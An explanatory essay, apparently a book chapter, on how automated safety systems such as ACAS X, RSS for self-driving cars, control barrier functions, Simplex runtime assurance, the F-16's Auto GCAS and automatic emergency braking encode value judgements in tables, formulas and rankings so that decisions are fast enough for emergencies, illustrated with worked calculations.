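One second before two aircraft meet, if they are at the same height, they have a 50% chance of colliding without advice and a 25% chance with it. A collision carries a penalty of 1 and giving advice a penalty of 0.01, so the expected penalties are 0.50 without advice and 0.26 with it. The program therefore stores "climb or descend" and 0.26. It fills in the other heights, then moves back one second. Climbing from the same height now has a 25% chance of leading to a state with an expected penalty of 0.26, a 50% chance of leading to one with 0.01, and a 25% chance of leading to one with 0. The average is 0.07, and the advice adds 0.01, for a total of 0.08.

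| Steps above the other aircraft | Best action 1 s before | Expected cost | Best action 2 s before | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | climb or descend | 0.26 | climb or descend | 0.08 |
| 1 | climb | 0.01 | climb | 0.0125 |
| 2 | no advice | 0 | no advice | 0.0025 |

In the bottom row, two seconds before the meeting, waiting scores better than giving advice at once, because the aircraft will probably stay clear and the system can still intervene a second later. In the real table, too, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it is sometimes best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

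Working backwards also avoids the exponential search that makes whole plans hard to judge. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that their model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe. But all trajectories that pass through the same state share one entry in the table, so an ordinary desktop computer can fill it in about 10 minutes.

### The value judgement inside the numbers

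The value judgements in ACAS X are in step 2. Slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, give example penalties of 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for reversing the advice and 0.009 for strengthening it. With these penalties, 100 needless alerts are as bad as one near collision, and an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If the penalty for an alert were 0.3 in the toy example, the table would contain no alerts, even for two aircraft at the same height one second before they meet.

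Needless alerts distract pilots, and a crew that has stopped trusting the system may ignore a correct alert. Neither the physics nor the optimisation program can determine how much weight these harms deserve.

Holland and colleagues describe how experts adjusted the penalties over 15 months and nine versions of the table. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that make pilots climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added one for advice that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing. This is the kind of deliberation about priorities for which, according to the objection, there is no time, and the team finished it before any of the encounters it would govern.

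The experts also distinguished near collisions that the system caused from those it failed to prevent, and usually examined the first kind more closely. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between killing and letting die.

Simulations compared the result with TCAS:

| Measure | 2012 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 47% lower | 59% lower |
| Alerts | 40% fewer | 50% fewer |
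| Disruptive climbs and descents | not given | 28% fewer |

The 2013 version gave 59% fewer alerts according to the paper's abstract, but 50% fewer according to its results section. In the simulated encounters, it reduced near collisions to 1.48% of the number without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS.

The 2012 version did worse than TCAS in one respect. It gave 38% more alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in their model. They later developed a separate table for that procedure. The designers had still failed to foresee a problem, but it appeared in a simulation instead of an accident, and they could correct it without reworking many interdependent rules.

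Some priorities are also missing from the table. To choose between climbing and descending, ACAS X uses the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they meet and the previous advice. It doesn't use the number of people on board, so a near collision carries the same penalty for a full airliner as for a nearly empty one.

ACAS X has two ways of breaking the kind of tie that the e-puck robot could not resolve. If two equipped aircraft meet, the one whose transponder has the lower address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The address has no moral significance, but comparing addresses always breaks the tie. With several intruders, the system finds each action's worst result across all of them and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Katz and colleagues give the example of two intruders at equal distances on opposite sides.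 Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system advises no manoeuvre, and unlike the e-puck it has a stored reason for going straight on.

### Fitting the table on board

The table for climbing and descending covers up to about 10 million states and takes up 300 megabytes. Drones often cannot climb as well as airliners, so a variant called ACAS Xu also advises turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the optimisation for this variant produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. It still took up about 2 gigabytes, while less than 120 megabytes would be acceptable on certified aircraft computers.

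Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table, about 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer. That could be too slow, because the system may have to consider 30 intruders and several possible positions for each within one second, on old hardware. So they split the task among 45 small networks and used only one at a time, which made the calculation 3% faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks led to slightly fewer near collisions than the table (1.45 against 1.47 per 10,000) and somewhat more reversals.

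A network can do well on average and still make errors in the cases that matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five networks from this line of research. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of the states where no action was necessary, but in only 57 to 70% of those that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues had found 90 to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network. The gap may exist because the five networks are smaller, or because the two teams used different versions of the table. A turn that differs from the table's is not always dangerous, since the networks did well in the simulated encounters.

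One remedy is to keep the original table entries wherever the network might be wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes such a hybrid, in which a verification program divides the possible situations into boxes and checks whether the network's output can differ from the table's anywhere in each box. Boniol and colleagues put the hybrid's size at 65 megabytes or more for one table, so it loses much of the network's saving in storage.

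Their own method loses no accuracy. A *binary decision diagram* is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. It reduced each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and returned the same advice in every state. The times per decision were:

| Version | Average | Longest measured |
|---|---|---|
| Full table, desktop computer | 123 µs | 8.0 ms |
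| Neural network, desktop computer | 1.6 µs | 3.0 ms |
| Decision diagram, desktop computer | 0.45 µs | 2.6 ms |
| Decision diagram, dedicated chip | 1.4 µs | 0.0022 ms |

On the desktop computer, the diagram's slowest decision took more than 5,000 times as long as the average one. The dedicated chip was slower on average but never took more than 2.2 microseconds, so it is the better choice for a hard deadline, although a measured maximum is not a proven worst-case execution time. All of these times are far shorter than the one second between updates or the five seconds that TCAS allows for a pilot to respond.

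Storing a judgement also lets people inspect it before the robot acts. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that earlier researchers had expected the system to have, and four of them failed in at least one of the five tables. It isn't obvious whether the tables or the expectations are wrong, but engineers can discuss that before any flight.

The diagrams store only the best advice, not the scores. They work only for a single intruder, because with several the system has to weigh the scores against one another. Similarly, a robot that stored only verdicts could not combine them when two emergencies coincided.

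### Can a table cover everything?

ACAS X works partly because its designers could describe an encounter with very few variables. In the version that Boniol and colleagues compressed, a table has 10 values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height, 41 for distance, 39 for each of two angles and 12 for each of two speeds, which gives nearly 90 million states. Adding one more variable with ten values would raise that to nearly 900 million.

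Researchers argued about this limit in the 1980s. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans*, which specify in advance a reaction to every situation a robot could meet within its domain. If something unexpected happened, the robot would observe the new situation and react to it without stopping to replan. In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg objected that such plans would be impossibly large for most interesting tasks.

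The arithmetic is simple if a situation consists of yes-or-no features, such as "there is a cyclist on the left". With n features, a complete table needs 2ⁿ rows:

| Features | Rows | Storage at one byte per row | Time to fill at one row per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 kilobyte | 17 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 megabyte | 2 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1.1 terabytes | 2.1 million years |

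Looking up a row is fast whether the table covers 20 questions or 40. The answers form a binary number, and the robot goes directly to the row with that number, which takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond even if the table is on a solid-state drive. The slow part is filling in the rows, which a person or program has to do at design time. At a millisecond per row, a program would take 17 minutes to fill in the table for 20 questions but 35 years for 40.

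Ginsberg argued that clever storage cannot make most tables much smaller. With two possible actions and n features, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ different tables, which is already more than 4 billion for five features. But there are at most 2ᵏ programs that are k bits long, so for 20 features, fewer than one table in a thousand has a description even 11 bits shorter than the table itself.

David Chapman replied in the same year that useful plans, unlike randomly chosen tables, have regularities that a robot can exploit by paying attention to only a few relevant things at a time. He described a program, Blockhead, that solved a block-stacking problem Ginsberg had posed as a challenge. Blockhead needed only a small set of fixed reactions because a simulated visual system picked out the blocks that mattered at each moment.

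The decision diagrams for ACAS Xu support Chapman, at least for one real task. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without the extra scores would be about 94 megabytes, so their diagrams are 34 to 52 times smaller and still exact. They attribute the small size to geometry, since neighbouring positions usually require the same turn.

Moral judgements may be less regular. Two scenes can differ only in whether the object in the road is a child or a plastic bag, and that difference changes the right action. Chapman's solution also depends on perception to pick out the relevant facts so that the robot can manage with few rules, but recognition was the part that failed in Tempe and San Francisco.

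### Ranking rules instead of listing situations

Designers can store priorities much more compactly if they rank the rules and let the robot work out which ones each action would break. Andrea Censi, Emilio Frazzoli and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in 2019 under the name *rulebooks*. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path violates it, with zero for no violation. To compare two paths, the car works down the ranking from the most important rule until it finds one on which their scores differ, then chooses the path with the lower score on that rule.

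Goodall's lawsuit makes a convenient example. The car can brake in its lane, or cross the line and hit an empty vehicle. The scores are invented:

| Rule, most important first | Pedestrian: brake | Pedestrian: cross | Plastic bag: brake | Plastic bag: cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit nobody (impact speed, km/h) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage no property (dollars) | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Stay in lane (metres over the line) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

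The car crosses the line to avoid the pedestrian because the top rule is enough to choose that path. For the plastic bag, both paths score zero on that rule, so the car compares the damage to property and brakes in its lane. The designers did not have to write a row for either situation.

A ranking of 20 rules settles 190 possible conflicts between pairs of rules. At five minutes each, people could review them all in 16 hours, compared with two years for a table with 20 features. A car that uses the ranking to compare 200 paths makes at most about 4,000 comparisons, which take 13 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor at ten cycles each. But it first has to predict the outcome of each path, which took 33 milliseconds in the earlier example of a planner with 200 paths and ten road users. So a rulebook lets people make the value judgement before an emergency, but the car still has to do most of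 the prediction during it.

In some emergencies, no path satisfies every rule. In 2021, Wei Xiao and colleagues published a method for self-driving cars that looks for a path obeying all the rules and, if there is none, relaxes the least important ones first. The car then breaks a rule about comfort or lane position before it breaks one about safety.

In a strict ranking, no benefit at a lower level can outweigh even the smallest difference at a higher one. If the top rule measured the probability of hitting somebody, a car might never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk. Designers have to decide which risks are small enough to count as zero, or put several interests on the same level and set how much each counts against the others. The same problem arises in Goodall's tunnel, where the car would swerve into the bus unless the pedestrian and the passengers shared a level.

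Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked when people disagree about their order or no law decides it. For some pairs of paths, the rules then don't rank either above the other, so the car needs a tie-breaker, much as ACAS X uses the transponder address.

Designers can test a ranking against public opinion before any car uses it. In 2021, Bassam Helou and colleagues showed people different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios and asked which they preferred. A rulebook that experts had written without seeing the answers predicted the preferences reasonably well from scores on 14 rules, although models trained on the answers could do better. The mismatches also revealed rules that needed changing and others the experts had left out.

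## Narrow rules with a fixed scope

Tables and rulebooks get large or slow because they are meant to cover driving or flying in general. Engineers can avoid much of this size and delay by writing a rule with *bounded scope*, which covers one kind of hazard, uses inputs the robot can measure, and applies only under stated conditions. Such a rule usually includes one fallback action that works under those conditions.

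Each of these limits saves time. With a rule for a single hazard, the robot doesn't have to rank competing interests while it is acting. If the rule's inputs are distances and speeds, the robot can often skip classification. With a fallback already chosen, the robot only checks whether the fallback would still work instead of searching for the best action.

### A safe distance behind another car

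Three researchers at the car technology company Mobileye built a set of driving rules on this principle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
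4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, a car needs to know how large a gap is safe. Suppose that two cars are driving in the same direction in one lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the designers consider reasonable. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up while it does so. The derivation has four steps:

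1. During the response time t, the rear car starts at speed v_r and accelerates at a. It covers v_r·t + a·t²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·t.
2. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the rule allows, and needs another (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) to stop.
3. The front car, starting at v_f and braking at b_max, stops after v_f²/(2·b_max).
4. The rear car must start at least as far back as the difference between its own distance and the front car's.

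This gives

d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The "max" only prevents the distance from being negative when the front car is much faster. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

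When the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may move freely within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at b_min or harder for as long as the situation stays dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how a theorem-proving program confirmed that the rule prevents collisions along the lane.

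### What extra speed is worth

In this illustrative example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The last column shows the same calculation for a car that always brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Response time | Safe distance, b_min = 4 | Safe distance, b_min = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 62.6 m | 29.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 43.2 m | 14.3 m |
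| 0.1 s | 28.5 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.01 s | 25.4 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 µs | 25.0 m | 0.0 m |

Cutting the response time from half a second to a tenth lets the car follow 14.6 metres closer. Cutting it from a tenth of a second to a microsecond, which is 100,000 times faster, gains only another 3.5 metres. Further cuts gain almost nothing, since an extra microsecond of delay adds only 35 micrometres to the safe distance.

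The remaining 25 metres come from the assumption that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car, and do not depend on computing speed. A car with a response time of half a second would gain 28.9 metres if it could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, more than it would gain from an infinitely fast computer. A faster processor therefore helps a car that takes half a second to respond, but a car that already responds in a tenth of a second would benefit more from good tyres.

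### Why the check takes so little time

The formula needs about 15 arithmetic operations. If each takes ten cycles, a 3 GHz processor finishes in about 50 nanoseconds. Applying the formula to ten road users takes half a microsecond, whereas comparing every joint future for ten road users took 98 milliseconds in the earlier example.

The fallback makes this possible. The car doesn't have to predict what the front car will do, because the formula assumes hard braking and any gentler behaviour leaves more room. It also doesn't have to look many seconds ahead because, by induction, a fallback that works now will still work later if the car starts it as soon as the gap becomes too small.

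The rules also have to avoid contradicting one another. In RSS, the car works out its proper response to each other vehicle separately, gets a limit on its acceleration from each, and obeys the lowest limit. This satisfies all of them, because a car that brakes hard enough for one vehicle ahead also brakes hard enough for those that require less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small addition could easily break this method. If a car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car ahead. Resolving that conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and needs a different proof.

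The proof matters to them because testing alone can't establish the level of safety they want. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. A billion hours at 30 miles an hour is 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even then, a good record could be luck, because a system that causes a fatal accident once in a million hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

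A proof guarantees safety only when its assumptions hold, though. If designers set b_max at 8 and the front car brakes at 10, the safe distance is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 23 km/h. The proof also assumes that the distances and speeds it uses are correct, so it would not have helped Uber's test car, whose software failed for several seconds to recognise that a pedestrian was in its path.

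### Value judgements in four numbers

Physics alone doesn't determine the rule's parameters, so someone has to choose them. A larger b_max protects the people in the rear car against a front car with unusually good brakes, but it requires a longer gap between the cars. As b_max grows without limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. At 72 km/h, with a response time of half a second, the safe distance then rises from 43 to 68 metres. If each car is 4.5 metres long, a lane would carry about 990 cars an hour instead of 1,510. Whoever sets b_max has to decide how many rear-end collisions to accept in exchange for the extra capacity.

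b_min sets how hard a car may have to brake, which affects its passengers and whoever is behind. The response time and the permitted acceleration are partly engineering facts, but they also determine how much carelessness the rule tolerates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set all four numbers, because they amount to the assumptions one driver may make about another. They derive the whole model from the legal *duty of care*, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

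*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS as a whole. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but the line between them depends on what a society accepts, so drivers in Rome and Oslo might draw it in different places.

Some value judgements are built into the RSS formulas. If two cars approach each other in one lane, the formulas require the one on the wrong side to brake harder. RSS also assigns responsibility for a collision rather than measuring its harm. A car that brakes for an obstacle while a lorry follows too closely has complied, even if the lorry then hits it, because keeping a safe distance was the lorry driver's job. A utilitarian might object that a slightly gentler stop would have hurt nobody. But RSS gets a good part of its speed from using responsibility, which is much easier to compute than total harm.

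### Robots near people

Factories use a similar formula. In a method called *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot measures its distance from the nearest person, slows down as the person approaches, and stops if the distance falls below a minimum. The formula comes from a technical specification of 2016, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, the revision of the main robot safety standard in 2025 took over the specification's content. In simplified form, the minimum is

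S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + s + C

where v_h is the speed of the person, v_r the speed of the robot, t_r the robot's reaction time, t_s the time it needs to stop, and s the distance it covers while stopping. C combines allowances for an outstretched arm and for errors in measuring both positions. Unless the person's speed is measured, engineers normally assume a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second towards the robot.

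Suppose that an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, and that the allowances come to 90 centimetres:

| Robot | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As described | 1.79 m |
| Reacts in 1 µs | 1.53 m |
| Reacts in 0.1 s but moves at half the speed | 1.39 m |

Halving the arm's speed helps more than a perfect computer would. (The last row assumes that the arm then stops in half the time.)

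The walking pace is again a value judgement as well as a measurement. Somebody who runs at 3 metres per second covers 56 centimetres more than the formula allows for before the arm has stopped. The standard makes this more acceptable by limiting where the rule applies. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the summary of its part on robot applications, lists exclusions that include military, medical, underwater and police robots, robots that care for people, and places open to the public. The care robot in the smoky room would fall outside the standard, which is honest but leaves the robot's designers without a formula.

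### Correcting a command as little as possible

*Control barrier functions* are less crude than rules that can only stop the robot. They change its commands only as far as safety requires, so it can carry on with its task. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the form that most roboticists now use, beginning in 2014 with cruise control for cars.

The designers write a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The robot must then satisfy

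dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

which means that the closer it gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge itself h is zero, so h can't fall any further. The constant γ sets how late and how sharply the robot reacts.

For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a person who is standing still, h is the distance minus 0.5, and h falls at the robot's speed as it approaches. With γ = 2 per second, the condition limits the speed to 2 × (distance − 0.5). The robot may approach at up to 3 metres per second from 2 metres away, 1 metre per second from 1 metre, and 0.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres. If its ordinary controller commands 1.5 metres per second, the rule changes nothing until the person is 1.25 metres away.

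In this example the robot only has to take the smaller of two numbers. With several joints and several hazards, it solves a *quadratic program*, which searches the commands that satisfy every condition for the one closest to the desired command. As a rough figure from engineering practice, a small quadratic program typically takes between a few microseconds and about a millisecond to solve on a modern processor. Calculating the desired command from camera images usually takes far longer.

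Two conditions can contradict each other, however. Suppose the robot is in a narrow corridor with a person 1 metre away on either side, both walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. When the conditions account for the people's movement, the one for the person on the right requires the robot to move left at 0.6 metres per second or more, and the one for the person on the left requires it to move right at least that fast. No command satisfies both, and the program reports this within microseconds.

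Designers usually deal with this by letting the program break a condition in exchange for a penalty, and the sizes of the penalties determine who gets more protection. If the penalties are the same for both people, the robot stands still, which is probably right here. If one of them is a child, the designers may want a different result.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can also leave the complex controller alone until it is about to cause an accident. This is *runtime assurance*. Lui Sha and colleagues worked out an early version in the 1990s, the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

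- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller, which performs worse but which engineers have checked thoroughly;
- a monitor, which normally passes on the complex controller's commands and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

Sha's standard example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites the Simplex papers, and RSS fits the Simplex pattern well. Its rules do not depend on how a car decides where to drive, so a monitor can apply them to any planner and use the proper response as the simple controller.

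The monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough that the controller could still keep the car safe if the switch happened one cycle later. In the car-following example, the response time t must therefore include the monitor's cycle as well as the time needed for sensing and for brake pressure to build. With 10 milliseconds for the cycle, 100 for sensing and 200 for the brakes, the safe distance is 36.1 metres. A monitor that checked every microsecond would reduce this by 37 centimetres.

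Only the monitor and the simple controller need a guaranteed worst-case execution time. If the complex controller spends two seconds on a difficult scene, the car loses some comfort or progress but stays safe as long as the monitor keeps running. This makes premise 3 much weaker, since a late judgement no longer leaves the car without control. However, the simple controller determines what happens in those moments, without using anything the complex controller might have worked out.

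The fallback action also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. Braking is a good choice for a car following another car but a poor one on a level crossing, and a plane can't stop in flight.

### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has used a rule of this kind in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

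The system has a single response, which is to roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. It repeatedly predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When it no longer does, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control.

By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres of height while it pulls out, plus another 177 metres if it first needs a second to roll upright. A 10-millisecond delay in the computer adds only 1.8 metres to that loss. A 10-metre error in the terrain map is as serious as a 56-millisecond delay.

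The designers ranked their requirements, and the order is surprising:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. On the second requirement, the Air Force's Air Combat Command explains that the system should activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and a system that kept taking control could spoil an attack or cause an accident. Pilots would also switch it off, so it would no longer prevent collisions.

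Unlike Asimov's First Law, this ranking puts doing no harm above preventing harm. In uncertain cases, Auto GCAS can therefore do nothing and still meet its two most important requirements.

The ranking also leads the system to act late. Its first save came in 2014, when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In another case, described by Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight test base, a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration. The aircraft recovered without him, which would have been impossible if the system had needed to wait for his judgement.

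| Source | Aircraft | People |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the system entered service, for the F-16's remaining life | 14 | 10 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin, undated | 12 | 13 |

The system has already saved more people than its makers forecast it ever would. The forecast appears in DefenceTalk, and the highest count of saves in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. But both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't show how often it activated needlessly or failed to activate. The claim that it can prevent 98% of these crashes also comes from the laboratory itself. Even so, a pilot who is unconscious in a dive at low altitude rarely survives by luck, so most of the saves are probably real.

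### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to ordinary cars. The system brakes if the car is about to hit something and the driver does not react. Manufacturers fit it to nearly all new cars in the United States, but some systems work better than others.

In May 2024, NHTSA set a common standard for automatic braking. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. It must also detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

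Manufacturers objected that the standard was too demanding. NHTSA left it largely unchanged in a November 2024 amendment, and the industry's main association went to court in January 2025. The amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) in the Federal Register, also fixed an error in the test scenario where a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

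On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet its automatic emergency braking requirements. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The extension is only a proposal, though some trade articles, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, treated it as final. Jacob points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the existing dates apply unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking.

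NHTSA's reason for the delay suggests that the bottleneck is recognising obstacles rather than applying the rule quickly. In its preliminary tests of cars from the 2025 model year, the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. Neither condition makes the rule slower to apply, but both make recognition harder. At 62 mph, a car needs about 54 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle, allowing 0.2 seconds for brake pressure to build up, so it must reliably recognise the vehicle from at least that far away. In the dark, its cameras capture less information.

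False alarms are the other difficulty. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle ahead. Some came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose lorry jackknifed on a snowy road in Michigan after its brakes came on for no reason. The magazine speaks for truckers and opposes a braking mandate for lorries, and a few complaints can't establish how common the fault is. Still, they show that braking isn't always a safe fallback. An empty lorry on snow and a loaded one on a dry road need different rules, and each rule should state the conditions it covers.

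### Weapons with seconds to respond

Military policy has used the shortage of time as an argument for automatic rules, because people react more slowly than computers. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, which is enough time for a computer to respond but barely enough for a crew.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems from this review. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" if

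- an operator supervises it;
- its targets are materiel, such as missiles, and not people;
- it defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

These conditions limit the exemption's scope. They establish in advance whose safety comes first, leaving the weapon to act on measurable inputs such as speed and direction. The Department of Defense still requires testing, and a weapon that can't complete an attack within its intended time and area has to stop the attack or request the operator's input.

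However, a rule that limits force to materiel protects people only if the system identifies its targets correctly. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was also defending itself against what seemed to be a missile, but the aircraft had two people aboard.

In June 2026, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, but no new version appears to have come out by the end of November. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions and gives an example of how a scope can become unclear between launch and attack. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether they may hunt for individual tanks that might have belonged to it.

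Militaries apply the argument from speed much more broadly in other documents. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon warns in the new text that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. A lack of time is a good reason to automate the interception of an incoming missile, which takes one narrow rule, but a poor reason to automate the choice of targets in general, which involves judgements about civilians and military value that no formula for distance can replace.

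### Gaps, conflicts and caution

The obvious weakness of narrow rules is that they leave gaps between the situations they cover. RSS needed a separate definition for cars driving towards each other, because the formula for following another car gives no sensible result there. Later researchers extended RSS further, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites versions for swerving and for uncertain perception. Each addition closes a gap but creates new boundaries between rules, and the robot has to recognise which situation it is in before it can apply any of them. Cruise's robotaxi had a rule for pulling over after a collision, but none for staying still when someone might be underneath it.

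Rules that work well alone can also conflict. An F-16 that pulls up to avoid a hill may climb into another aircraft. The Air Force developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions and then began work on combining it with the ground-avoidance system, which suggests that the two could not simply run side by side. ACAS X avoids some of these conflicts by comparing stored costs, but only for one type of hazard. RSS avoids them by allowing only rules that require the same kind of action. This is elegant, but it excludes some helpful actions, such as speeding up to escape a car approaching from behind.

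Over-caution depends partly on a rule's parameters. A self-driving car that leaves 43 metres at 72 km/h is slightly more careful than the "two-second rule" taught to many drivers, which gives 40 metres. On a busy road, other drivers will move into the gap, and the car has to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject rules under which a car may never affect anyone else's driving, because it would then block traffic. They also note that a car could avoid every possible collision only by staying in the car park. The best argument for spending money on a faster response is that it reduces over-caution, but the table of safe distances shows that making the response faster soon stops helping.

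Narrow rules don't cover hazards that nobody listed. This is the most serious criticism of them, because no choice of parameters fixes it. Auto GCAS will not help a pilot with a failed engine, and a following-distance rule will not stop a car before a collapsed bridge. Defenders can reply that a narrow rule doesn't have to cover everything if something else is in control the rest of the time. A pilot flies the F-16 until Auto GCAS takes over in the last second or two, and a driver is supposed to be watching the road in a car with emergency braking.

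A fully autonomous robot has no person to handle the situations its narrow rules leave out, so it needs another controller for them. That controller has to make the judgements about harm that the rules were designed to avoid. The rules limit the damage the robot can do through the hazards they list, but how well it behaves otherwise depends on the controller.

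## Learned policies in place of written rules

That other controller could be a *learned policy*, a function from what the robot observes to what it does. Instead of writing its rules, engineers fit it to recordings of people doing the task, or let it practise in simulation and reward it for good results. The policy is usually a neural network, and its main appeal in an emergency is that it takes about as long to process a hard scene as an easy one.

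### One pass through fixed layers

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of stored *weights* W, adds another stored list b and applies a simple function f to each result:

y = f(W·x + b)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications. That number depends only on the layer's size, so it is the same whether the robot faces an empty road or a crowd of children. Ten such layers need 10 million multiplications, which take one millisecond on a processor that does 10 billion a second.

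The search takes place during training. A program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If running the network once takes 2 milliseconds, correcting the weights triples that time, and training needs a billion such steps, then training would take a single processor 69 days, but each decision on the road would still take 2 milliseconds.

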